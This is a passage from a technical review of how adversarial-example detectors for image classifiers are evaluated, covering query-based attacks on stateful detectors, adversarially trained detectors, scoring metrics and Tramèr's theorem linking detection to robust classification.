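On CIFAR-10, this is very weak evidence that the new detector resists OARS, because their versions of OARS also had a success rate of 0% against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98% against Blacklight for the same two attacks.

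The ImageNet result is better evidence, since OARS did beat Blacklight there, on 35% of images with HSJA and 55% with Boundary. But the successful Boundary attacks needed 41,073 queries on average, so a detector that made them use a quarter more would have pushed many of them past the limit. The sample is also so small that an attack that works on 14% of images would fail on all 20 about one time in twenty. NES and SurFree would have been more demanding choices, since they did best against Blacklight on ImageNet in Feng and colleagues' tests.

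Lee and colleagues argue that OARS can get past their detector only by adding substantial noise, which would defeat the purpose of an adversarial example. But they measured the noise in the attacker's test queries, and only the final image has to stay within the perturbation budget.

Even in the queries, the noise isn't very strong. The strongest noise in their results is uniform between −20 and 20. If this is on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the root-mean-square change is 20/√3, or about 11.5. That is 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly less than the 0.05 that Feng and colleagues allowed for finished adversarial examples.

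A better argument for the detector is that stronger noise gives a less accurate gradient, so the attacker needs more queries and may never get close enough to the original image. The random rounding also sometimes lets two similar queries pass by luck, which makes OARS's binary search settle on noise that is too weak. An attacker could respond by repeating the search or adding a safety margin. Until someone tries this with a larger query limit, it is hard to tell whether the detector stops OARS in general or only disrupts this version.

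### Accounts, memory and query limits

Chen and colleagues' results are meaningful only if accounts are hard to get. Feng and colleagues found that newer attacks needed very few accounts, even without OARS. SurFree needed an average of three to get past the 2019 detector, and Square needed two. However, these attacks could succeed by causing any wrong label, while the 2019 tests required a particular one.

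Blacklight avoids this problem by sharing one history among all users, but no service can store every query forever. Li and colleagues assume the history is reset every day or two. A patient attacker could send one query after each reset. The fastest attack in their results needed 1,009 queries on an unprotected classifier, which would take nearly three years at one a day. For an account-based history that deletes queries after 100 hours, Chen and colleagues estimate that their best attack would take over a year to avoid all 97 detections. If the history instead holds the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can flush it with unrelated images, which would take about 970,000 queries.

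When Lee and colleagues' detector runs short of space, it also drops groups of similar queries that have not grown recently. An attacker might be able to force this by sending many other groups of similar images.

The tests also set different query limits, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Li's and Feng's groups both allowed 100,000 queries, Lee's allowed 50,000, and Chen's allowed 200,000 for the Boundary attack and up to 5 million in one experiment with NES. All of these tests assume that the attacker wants to alter a particular image. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who would accept any mistake could send unaltered photographs to their classifier, which is 92% accurate, and expect an error after about 13.

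A detector that checks query histories can't catch an adversarial example made on a substitute model, and Feng and colleagues leave such attacks out of their tests. Chen and colleagues suggest combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples made for other models. This cut the success rate of untargeted Carlini–Wagner images made on a substitute from 59% to 16%. It also raised the error rate on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%, so many of the remaining successes may be images that the classifier would have got wrong without the attack.

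## Detectors trained against attackers who know them

Developers can train a detector on adversarial examples, just as they can train a classifier to resist them. If those examples come from an attacker who knows the detector, both the design and the test of the detector rely on an assumption about how strong that attacker is.

### The training loop

Each round of training has four steps:

1. Take a batch of clean images.
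2. Attack the current detector, usually together with the classifier, to make adversarial examples that it passes as clean.
3. Update the detector's weights so that it flags these examples and still passes clean images.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

The examples have to be new each time, because every update changes the detector's weaknesses. For a detector D with weights φ, the loop tries to solve

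minimise over φ:  E[ℓ(D(x), clean)] + E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(D(x + δ), adversarial)]

The maximum in the second term is the inner attack. Developers can't feasibly compute it exactly for a deep network, so they approximate it, usually with a form of PGD.

The inner attack has to be fast because it runs on every image in every pass through the data. Twenty passes through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images require a million attacks. If a gradient step takes a millisecond, the million attacks take about two hours at 7 steps each, 28 hours at 100, and more than six years at the 200,000 steps of the most thorough Carlini–Wagner attack.

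If the inner attack is weak, the detector may learn to spot only the pattern that attack leaves, as networks trained on FGSM images can. It may then miss adversarial examples that lack this pattern.

### Static and dynamic adversaries

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) proposed repeatedly training their detector, a small network attached to a classifier's inner layers, against attacks made with knowledge of it. They distinguish a static adversary, who attacks only the classifier, from a dynamic one, who also has the detector's gradients. These correspond to the zero-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers.

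They began by training detectors on fixed sets of examples from static adversaries. On a small set of ImageNet photographs, a detector trained on FGSM was right 89% of the time on FGSM but only 61% on the L2 version of DeepFool, an iterative attack that moves an image towards the nearest class boundary. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing scores 50%. A detector trained on that version of DeepFool scored 85% on it and 84% on FGSM. Training on the stronger attack did not always help this much. On CIFAR-10, the DeepFool detectors did poorly on other attacks.

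The dynamic adversary combines the two gradients at each step:

xᵏ⁺¹ = clip(xᵏ + α[(1 − σ)·sign(∇ℓ_C) + σ·sign(∇ℓ_D)])

Here ℓ_C is the classifier's loss, ℓ_D is the detector's loss for the answer "adversarial", and σ sets the weight given to evading the detector. This extends a 10-step attack and reduces its step size from 1/255 to 0.25/255. The perturbation budget was only 1/255, compared with the 8/255 that later became common.

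On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on static examples dropped to near chance when σ was 0.3 or 0.4, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector in the loop, altering each image with probability 0.5 and drawing σ at random between 0 and 1. Its accuracy was above 70% for every σ they tried. This is a clear improvement, but the result is modest because, at a false positive rate of 5%, an accuracy of 70% would mean catching 45% of adversarial examples.

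The detector was trained and tested against the same attack, with the same budget and range of σ, so other joint attacks remain untested. This attack is also crude, because it takes the signs of the two gradients before adding them. Where the signs are opposite and σ is below 0.5, the classifier's gradient always sets the direction of the change to the pixel, however small that gradient is. If the attack added the gradients first, the larger one would set the direction at each pixel, so the attacker could prioritize fooling the detector only at the pixels where that matters most.

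Metzen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the hardened detector is harder to fool. There may be fewer images that fool both the classifier and the detector, or such images may have become harder for gradient descent to find. The second would be a form of gradient masking, and a better search could still find the images.

Carlini and Wagner later defeated Metzen's detector, but they had trained it the same way as Gong's, on a fixed set of adversarial examples. They report no test of the version trained in the loop, so their result doesn't show whether the hardening worked.

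### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, train a separate detector hₖ for each class k. It learns to accept clean images of its own class and reject altered images of all the others:

minimise  E[ℓ(hₖ(x), 1)] over images of class k
 + E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(hₖ(x + δ), 0)] over images of other classes

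The training is asymmetrical because the attack alters only the images from other classes.

This inner attack ignores the classifier, so it can use any change within the budget, whereas a real attacker must also fool the classifier. A detector that resisted all of these changes would therefore resist every joint attack. Yin and colleagues call this a performance guarantee, but it holds only if the inner attack always finds the worst change, which PGD can't ensure.

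One of their experiments shows what a weak inner attack does. They trained two detectors for the same class with a budget of 2/255 and 10 PGD steps, changing only the step size. The table gives the AUC:

| Test attack | Trained with steps of 0.5/255 | Trained with steps of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps of 0.5/255 | 0.987 | 0.997 |
| 40 steps of 0.1/255 | 0.989 | 0.885 |

The detector trained with larger steps did better in the quick test but much worse in the finer one. During training, it separated the altered images perfectly in fewer than 100 updates but got worse at telling clean images of its own class from clean images of others. Yin and colleagues conclude that large steps produce images that are essentially noise, which the detector recognises easily and learns little from. The step size that Mądry and colleagues had used to harden a CIFAR-10 classifier also failed to harden these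 detectors.

For their main CIFAR-10 detectors, they used 40 steps of 0.5/255 and a budget of 8/255. They retested two of the ten with up to 500 steps, and the AUC barely changed. For the first, it fell from 0.923 to 0.920. These two clearly resist attacks longer than 40 steps. But under the 40-step attack, the AUC ranged from 0.79 to 0.96 across the ten detectors, and an attacker who will accept any wrong label can target the class whose detector is weakest.

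Yin and colleagues combine the detectors in two ways. In the integrated system, an ordinary classifier labels the image, and the detector for that label then accepts or rejects it. The generative system uses the detectors alone, choosing the class whose detector gives the highest score and rejecting the image if that score is low.

Their joint attack on the integrated system first made the classifier mislabel the input, then raised the highest score among all the wrong classes' detectors. But if the classifier labels the input "dog", only the dog detector matters, and the attack might raise the truck detector's score instead. The attack on the generative system had a similar fault, since raising every detector's score equally leaves the label unchanged.

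Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry corrected this in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They picked one wrong class at a time, made the system choose it, and then raised that class's detector score. They ran 100 PGD steps for each of the nine wrong classes and kept the best result. With a false positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy (the share of images on which the attack fails) changed as follows:

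| System | Yin's joint attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 30% | 11% |
| Generative | 55% | 37% |

The attack used the same budget and basic algorithm as Yin's evaluation, so its greater success probably came mostly from choosing the right goal. The 500-step tests couldn't have exposed the problem, because they attacked one detector at a time.

The four researchers had expected this defence to hold, and they found no sign of gradient masking. Doubling the steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only another 1%, so the true accuracy is probably close to 37%. That is lower than the 47% that Yin and colleagues measured for Mądry's adversarially trained classifier, a single network that runs about ten times faster.

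The loop may be part of the problem. It trains the wrong classes' detectors to give altered images low scores, but it doesn't train the right class's detector to keep its score high when someone alters an image of that class. An attacker can exploit this gap in the generative system by lowering the right detector's score. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* suggests training all the detectors on altered versions of every image.

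### Fortify the Guardian

In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) introduced RADAR, a method that hardens a separate detector and leaves the classifier unchanged. They trained six detectors on images made with ordinary PGD, then for 20 more passes through the data on images generated during training with orthogonal gradient descent, Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the classifier and detector together. The attack took 100 steps of size 0.03 within a budget of 16/255, with pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale.

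The table shows average results against the same orthogonal attack, with success rates at a 5% false positive rate. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The ImageNet tests used 50 classes because training detectors this way takes a lot of computation.

| Images | AUC before | AUC after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
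| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

An AUC of 0.00 means that the detector scored the adversarial images as less suspicious than almost any clean image. The improvement is very large, and the results were nearly the same with selective gradient descent, the other attack by Bryniarski and colleagues. But both test attacks are very similar to the inner attack, and several results suggest that they were too weak.

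Attack success generally fell as the budget grew. It reached 17% at some smaller budgets on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet but was close to zero at 16/255. This is a warning sign that the attack is faulty, because a larger budget can't make the attacker's task harder, though Lapid and colleagues take it as a sign of better detection. Most likely, the attack uses more of the budget than it needs, and the detectors have learned to spot large changes. Metzen and colleagues had already found that detectors trained with a large budget did poorly on smaller changes.

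On ImageNet, the hardened ResNet-18 detector had an AUC of 1.00 against both joint attacks. Its AUC against ordinary PGD, which doesn't take the detector into account, fell from 1.00 before hardening to 0.95 after. The journal version of *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) attributes the lower figure to the network's shallow architecture, but that doesn't explain why the same network did better against attackers who were trying to evade it.

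The steps were also large, at almost half the budget. Yin's fragile detector was trained against an inner attack with about the same ratio of step size to budget, and a test with much finer steps showed that it was fragile. Lapid and colleagues tried other step sizes when choosing their training settings, but report only 0.03 for the test attacks. If they kept 0.03 in their tests at ε = 0.01, each step was three times the budget, and the attack could do little more than flip pixels between their highest and lowest allowed values.

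They also found that the attacker's loss levelled off after a few steps at a much higher value than before, and they interpreted this as resilience. A detector with misleading gradients would produce the same curve. Attacks with smaller steps, random restarts or feature matching could help distinguish the two explanations, as could an L2 attack or one that doesn't use gradients. No one seems to have independently re-evaluated RADAR.

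### Learning to Verify

Vashagh and Razavi-Far start their second network as a copy of the classifier and train it to give altered images their original labels. Their inner attack takes only 7 PGD steps of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255. It minimises

ℓ_F(x′, t) − ℓ_V(x′, y) + 0.05·G(x′, t)

The first term pushes the classifier F towards a wrong label t, and the second pushes the network V away from the true label y. The third term, G, is small when the classifier's activations resemble those of clean images of class t, so minimizing it helps disguise the adversarial image as one of them.

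The training loop accounts for nearly all of the detector's strength. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, 99.8% of adversarial examples got past the detector trained without the loop, and 53.8% got past the one trained with it. The camouflage term seems to have made the detector weaker. Over three runs, an average of 57% of examples got past the full version, compared with 51% without the term. This may be because seven attack steps are too few to optimize a third objective. However, the term made the second network more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images.

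The second term doesn't quite match the attacker's goal either. An image gets past the detector only if V gives the wrong label t a high probability, but the inner attack just pushes V away from y. If the classifier labels an image "dog" and V labels it "truck", the inner attack has done well on both terms, yet the detector would flag the image.

The tests were considerably harder than the training. They took 80 steps or more and attacked the detector's score directly, which makes the modest results more believable than RADAR's near-perfect ones. The three L∞ tests kept the training budget, though, and two of them used PGD. The L2 test, a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack with a budget of 3.0, was the real departure. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that got past the detector:

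| Images | L∞, PGD | L2, Carlini–Wagner style |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 | 51% | 38% |

The 38% is weak evidence that the detector can resist L2 attacks. STL-10 images are 96 × 96 pixels, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 5.2, compared with 1.74 for CIFAR-10. Unless the developers shrank the images, an L2 budget of 3.0 was a much tighter limit on STL-10 than on the other two collections.

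Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose studying loops that include several attacks and distance measures. This would address the clearest gap in their results, though each added attack makes training slower. Their code is public, but nobody seems to have published an independent test since the paper appeared in November 2026.

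## How results are scored and checked for plausibility

Evaluations of detectors report detection rates, AUCs, success rates or average distortions, and a detector can look strong on one of these measures but weak on another. Robust accuracy with detection puts detectors on the same scale as classifiers. With results on that scale, readers can use a theorem from 2022 to quickly check whether a detector's reported results are believable.

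### Accuracy and AUC

Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful or entirely useless. If half of the test images are adversarial, a detector that flags no clean images and catches a fifth of the adversarial ones is right 60% of the time. A detector that catches every adversarial image but flags 80% of the clean ones is also right 60% of the time. Carlini and Wagner therefore want developers to report both the true and the false positive rate. They suggest giving at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, and preferably the whole ROC curve, which plots one rate against the other for every threshold.

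The AUC condenses that curve into one number, and very different curves can have the same area. Take two invented detectors:

| Detector | Attacks caught at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 20% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 81% | 84% | 0.90 |
| B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.90 |

Detector A gives 80% of the attacks a higher suspicion score than any clean image, but can't distinguish the rest from clean images at all. Detector B scores every attack higher than 90% of clean images but lower than the other 10%. A system that has to keep false alarms rare could use A but not B.

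Half the width of the ROC graph covers false positive rates above 50%, which hardly any system could tolerate. When Bryniarski and colleagues attacked the Honeypot detector, it did better than guessing only at false positive rates above 70%, where its performance adds to the AUC but has no practical use.

### When attacks are rare

Test sets often contain about as many adversarial images as clean ones, but a real system may receive very few attacks. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images, 100 of them attacks, and its detector has a false positive rate of 5%. The detector wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images. Even if it also catches every attack, only 100 of its 5,095 alarms are real, or about 2%.

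In general, if a share p of the inputs are attacks, then

share of alarms that are real = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. For the same service, with a detector that misses nothing:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 50% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 91% |

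Real detectors also miss attacks. If the service's detector caught attacks at the rates that Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured under their L∞ attack on CIFAR-10, the service would get 39 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones at a false positive rate of 5%. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would get 22 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

Overall accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack at a 5% false positive rate is right about 95% of the time, while a program that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time.

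How much false alarms matter depends on how the system responds to an alarm. If a person spends two minutes on each one, checking 5,095 alarms to find 100 attacks takes 170 hours, though checking all 100,000 images would take about twenty times as long. If the system only asks the user for another photograph, a 5% false alarm rate may be tolerable. The share of images that are attacks can also change quickly, since the attacker decides when to send them.

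Very low false positive rates are hard to measure. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so a rate of 0.1% means about ten flagged images, and chance alone could easily make that seven or thirteen.

### Smallest distortion or a fixed budget

Evaluators who report average distortion, as Carlini and Wagner mostly did, don't have to choose a perturbation budget, but two detectors with the same average can perform very differently at a given budget. Suppose an attacker needs a change of length 2 on every image to beat one detector, and 0.5 on half of the images and 3.5 on the rest to beat another. Both average 2. With a budget of 1, the attacker never beats the first detector but beats the second half the time. With a budget of 3, the attacker always beats the first but still beats the second only half the time.

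A percentage increase in distortion can also exaggerate a detector's benefit. The 34% increase for Metzen's detector was only from an average of 0.169 to 0.227. Both figures are far below 0.5, a standard L2 budget for CIFAR-10, so a test at that budget would probably have shown almost no benefit from the detector.

Fixing the budget has the opposite weakness, because it reveals little about how the detector does at other budgets. The same detector might have looked quite good in a test at 0.2. It is most informative to find the smallest successful change for each image and plot the share of images on which the attack succeeds at each budget. The measured distortion is still an upper limit on what the attacker needs, because a better search might find a smaller change. Images on which the search fails have no distortion to average, but they still need to be counted.

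### Success rate at a fixed false positive rate

Bryniarski and colleagues fixed both the perturbation budget and the false positive rate. Their measure, SR@N, is the success rate when the detector flags N% of clean images. An evaluator can compute it in three steps:

1. Run the detector on clean images and set the threshold τ so that it flags N% of them.
2. Attack each test image, aiming for a randomly chosen wrong label.
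3. Count the share of attacks that produce that label with a suspicion score below τ.

An SR@5 of 94% could mean that the classifier gave the target label to 94% of the images and the detector caught none of them. It could also mean that the classifier gave the target label to every image and the detector caught 6%. Both cases get the same score, which is reasonable because the attacker gets the same number of images through.

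Bryniarski and colleagues chose a 5% false positive rate because many earlier papers had used it, and they added SR@50 as an extreme case. A detector that flags half of all clean images roughly halves the system's accuracy, so if attacks still succeed at that rate, no practical threshold will make the detector effective. Against the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector with ε = 0.01, attacks using orthogonal steps succeeded 93% of the time at a 5% false positive rate and 77% at a 50% rate.

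An ROC curve drawn from a single set of adversarial images can't fully replace this measure. The attacker may have stopped changing each image once it passed one threshold, and could have made different images for a stricter one. The evaluator should run the attack again for each threshold, unless the attack keeps lowering the suspicion score, as selective and orthogonal steps do.

Random targets make it harder for an attacker to achieve a high SR@N. If targeted attacks usually succeed, untargeted ones will too, so a high targeted success rate is strong evidence against the detector. A low rate is much weaker evidence in its favor, because an attacker who accepts any wrong label on CIFAR-10 can try all nine. If each attempt worked 10% of the time and the attempts were independent, at least one would work on 61% of images.

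### Robust accuracy with detection

SR@N also leaves out the classifier's ordinary mistakes. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a measure that includes them. Write H(x) for the output of the whole system, which is either a label or "reject". The system is robust on an image x with true label y if

H(x) = y, and
H(x′) is y or "reject" for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

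where d is the measure of distance. Robust accuracy with detection is the share of images for which both conditions hold. (Tramèr mostly works with its complement, the robust risk with detection.) A system that rejects everything scores zero, because it fails the first condition on every image.

For example, suppose the classifier mislabels 50 of 1,000 clean images and the detector wrongly flags another 40. If the attacker can beat the system on 300 of the remaining 910, robust accuracy with detection is 61%.

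Most papers on detectors don't report this figure, but a lower limit follows from three error rates that many of them do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (clean error + false positive rate + false negative rate)

The clean error is the share of clean images that the classifier mislabels, and the false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. The limit is pessimistic because it can count an image twice, for example when the classifier mislabels it and the detector also flags it.

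The measure counts a rejected clean image as a full error. This is rather harsh on detectors, because asking for another photograph is often much less harmful than acting on a wrong label. But the measure allows a direct comparison with classifiers that have no detector.

### A slow classifier built from a detector

Tramèr proved that the following two claims about CIFAR-10 are equivalent if computing time doesn't matter. The first is that a classifier labels 90% of images correctly under any L∞ change up to 4/255. The second is that a system that includes a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. In 2022, the first claim would have met with disbelief, because the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. The second would probably have seemed more plausible, since people generally considered detection easier.

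The theorem says that if a system H has robust accuracy with detection A at distance ε, then someone can build a classifier B from it that never rejects anything and has a robust accuracy of at least A at distance ε/2. B works like this:

1. Run H on the input x′. If H gives a label, return that label.
2. If H rejects x′, search for an input x″ within ε/2 of x′ that H accepts, and return H's label for x″.
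3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

To see why B is robust, take any image x on which H is robust at distance ε, and let the attacker change it to x′, with d(x, x′) ≤ ε/2. If H accepts x′, it must assign the label y, because x′ is within ε of x.

If H rejects x′, the search in step 2 is sure to have something to find, because the original image x lies within ε/2 of x′ and H accepts it. B doesn't know which image is the original and may find a different x″. But by the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

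d(x, x″) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, x″) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x″ is also within ε of x, and since H accepts it, H must give it the label y. B is therefore right in both cases, so it is robust at ε/2 on every image where H is robust at ε. B also labels at least as many clean images correctly as H does, since it copies H whenever H gives a label.

With ε = 8/255, for example, the attacker can move a red value from 120 to at most 124. B then searches only between 120 and 128, within 8 steps of the original.

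Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid words are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, or correct one by choosing the nearest valid word. Correction covers half as many errors as detection, just as B covers half the distance.

Conversely, a second theorem shows how to turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects x′ whenever any input within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepted an x′ within ε of a clean input x and gave it the wrong label. Every input within ε/2 of x′ would then have the same wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x′. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier gives the right label. (Tramèr states this theorem for any measure of distance, but the proof needs a midpoint, which exists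 for L2 and L∞.) However, the new system accepts and correctly labels only the clean images on which the classifier was robust.

Some known limits on classifiers therefore apply to detectors too. Tsipras and colleagues proved that for certain tasks, no classifier can be both highly accurate on clean inputs and robust at some distance ε. This means no detector for those tasks can be both accurate and robust at 2ε. Tramèr's paper gives this distance as ε/2, but the theorem supports only 2ε.

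### Checking fourteen detectors

Tramèr used the first theorem to check 14 published detectors. He worked out the robust accuracy with detection that each paper's results implied at distance ε, and compared it with the accuracy of the best robust classifier he knew of at ε/2.

One of the detectors comes from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020), by Raghuram and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 its classifier mislabels 5% of clean images. Under an attack designed for the detector, with an L2 budget of 4, it misses at most 19% of adversarial images at a false positive rate of at most 20%. The lower limit is then

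1 − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%

The theorem implies that there should be a slow classifier with 56% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 2, and that anyone with the detector could write it down. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%. He concludes that the attack was probably far from the strongest possible.

The same detector's MNIST result fails a simpler check. The paper reports that the detector misses at most 5% of attacks with an L2 budget of 8.9, but that budget is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker could therefore often replace a 3 with a clean image of an 8, which the detector would normally accept, since it accepts at least 80% of clean images.

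The table shows the results for ten of the detectors. All the figures for detectors are lower limits.

| Detector | Images | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | L2, 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
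| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| NIC | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| NIC | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a classifier more robust than any then known. The exceptions were Roth's detector and one by Jha and colleagues. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far better than the state of the art, which is fair for most of the 12 but not all. For example, a detector by Yu and colleagues implied a robust accuracy of 7% on ImageNet, compared with 5% for the best classifier.

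None of these papers claimed a breakthrough in classification. Tramèr is reminded of one of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a mathematical proof is wrong: the approach "seems to yield something much stronger and maybe even false".

A detector that passes the check may still be worthless. Roth's detector passed, and the Honeypot detector passes by a similar calculation, but later attacks evaded both. The Honeypot classifier mislabels 13% of clean images, and its developers' results correspond to an SR@5 of 2% at ε = 0.01. Together, these figures imply a robust accuracy of about 80% at ε = 0.005 (about 1.3/255), which would not have been surprising.

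### Whether a slow classifier would be surprising

The theorem doesn't show that any of the 12 results is wrong. B might exist and be that robust, because it uses far more computation than ordinary classifiers do.

Tramèr thinks this unlikely because robustness seems to depend more on data than on computing power. Adversarially trained networks can already classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but they do much worse on new images. Schmidt and colleagues proved that for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more training data however much computation it uses. B needs no more data than the detector, and it uses its extra computation only after training. This is a good reason for suspicion but not a proof, since nobody has shown that such computation can't help on real photographs.

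A more ordinary explanation fits most of the 12 cases. The developers had tested their detectors only on a fixed set of attacks, and Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. Developers who claimed only that their detector caught FGSM images may have measured that correctly. For them, the check shows that the measured rate can't plausibly hold against every attacker, but it doesn't show that they made a mistake in the experiment.

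Tramèr also chose the 14 detectors partly because their papers made the calculation easy, so the 12 out of 14 is not an estimate for detectors in general. He left out papers that report only an AUC, because he could derive no useful limit from it. An AUC does guarantee that at some threshold the false positive and false negative rates add up to at most √(2(1 − AUC)), but for an AUC of 0.9 that limit is about 45%.

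### Results with a mathematical guarantee

Certified defences come with a proof that no change within the budget can succeed on a given image, so their figures don't depend on how good an attack is. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues, both on CIFAR-10:

| L∞ budget for the detector | Detector at this budget | Classifier at half this budget |
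|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures nearly match, as the theorems would suggest if neither approach had a hidden advantage. The detector also runs fast, unlike the one in the second theorem.

Two pairs of numbers are not much evidence, and Tramèr grants that the comparison means less here. Extra computation can clearly help with certification, because a program with unlimited time could check every image within the budget. Still, these are the only results in the comparison that a better attack can't overturn, and they show no sign that detection avoids the limits on classification.

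### Where the theorem doesn't apply

B is too slow to use in practice. There are up to about 10²⁹³¹ images within 4/255 of a CIFAR-10 image, and for a detector based on a deep network, no known method is guaranteed to find one that the detector accepts in reasonable time. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a detector that is much faster than any equally good classifier. Results showing that some robust classifiers are hard to compute don't imply the same for detectors.

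The proof also needs a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The usual measure for stickers and other patches, the number of pixels in a single connected patch, does not satisfy it. Suppose the attacker covers a 5 × 5 square in one corner of a CIFAR-10 image, and B's search then changes a 5 × 5 square in the opposite corner. Each change has size 25, but the smallest square patch that covers both is the whole image, which has 1,024 pixels. A detector that resists patches of size 50 might therefore mislabel the image B finds.

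The theorem covers systems that choose from a fixed list of labels. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some tasks in which a model generates its output, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than using extra computation to correct the model's answers. Someone testing a detector for a chatbot therefore can't assume the factor of two applies.

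### The comparison with current classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since Tramèr's survey, so a claim that looked like a breakthrough in 2022 might look ordinary now. The usual place to check is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular model. These are the best known results in three of its categories:

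| Images | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

In the first category, RobustBench ranks the model MeanSparse second. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but a stronger attack cut that to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only the AutoAttack scores and so names MeanSparse the most robust model. The ranking can therefore depend on which attack is used, even for classifiers. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so there may be better models that aren't listed.

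*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, accepts only classifiers that make no random choices and run no search while classifying, because randomness and search often just mask gradients.

The leaderboard covers few budgets, but any classifier's robust accuracy can only fall as the budget grows. Its figures therefore set a ceiling for its models at larger budgets. With the L2 and ImageNet figures from RobustBench, four of the 12 claims are still clearly above that ceiling:

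| Detector | Images | What the theorem implies for a classifier | Ceiling from the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | 90% at L2 0.85 | 84.97% (at 0.5) |
| Lee, Lee, Lee and Shin | CIFAR-10 | 81% at L∞ 10/255 | 73.71% (at 8/255) |
| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | CIFAR-10 | 80% at L∞ 13/255 | 73.71% (at 8/255) |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 76% at L∞ 5/255 | 59.68% (at 4/255) |

A fifth figure, NIC's 96% on CIFAR-10, is higher than the best clean accuracy of any model in the L∞ category, 95.23%. Raghuram's 56% can't be updated this way, because that would require a comparison at an L2 distance of 2, and a ceiling of 84.97% at 0.5 doesn't show how well today's classifiers could do at 2.

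These figures may understate the gaps, because the theorem uses no extra training data, while the leading L∞ classifier on CIFAR-10 was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

The same arithmetic applies to newer detectors. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, attacks on RADAR, Lapid and colleagues' hardened detector, succeeded only 1% of the time at a false positive rate of 5%. Even if the classifier mislabels 10% of clean images, that result implies a classifier with 84% robust accuracy at 8/255, about ten points better than the leaderboard's best. This is another reason to suspect that the attacks were too weak. At some smaller budgets they succeeded 17% of the time, and using that rate instead gives an unremarkable 68%.

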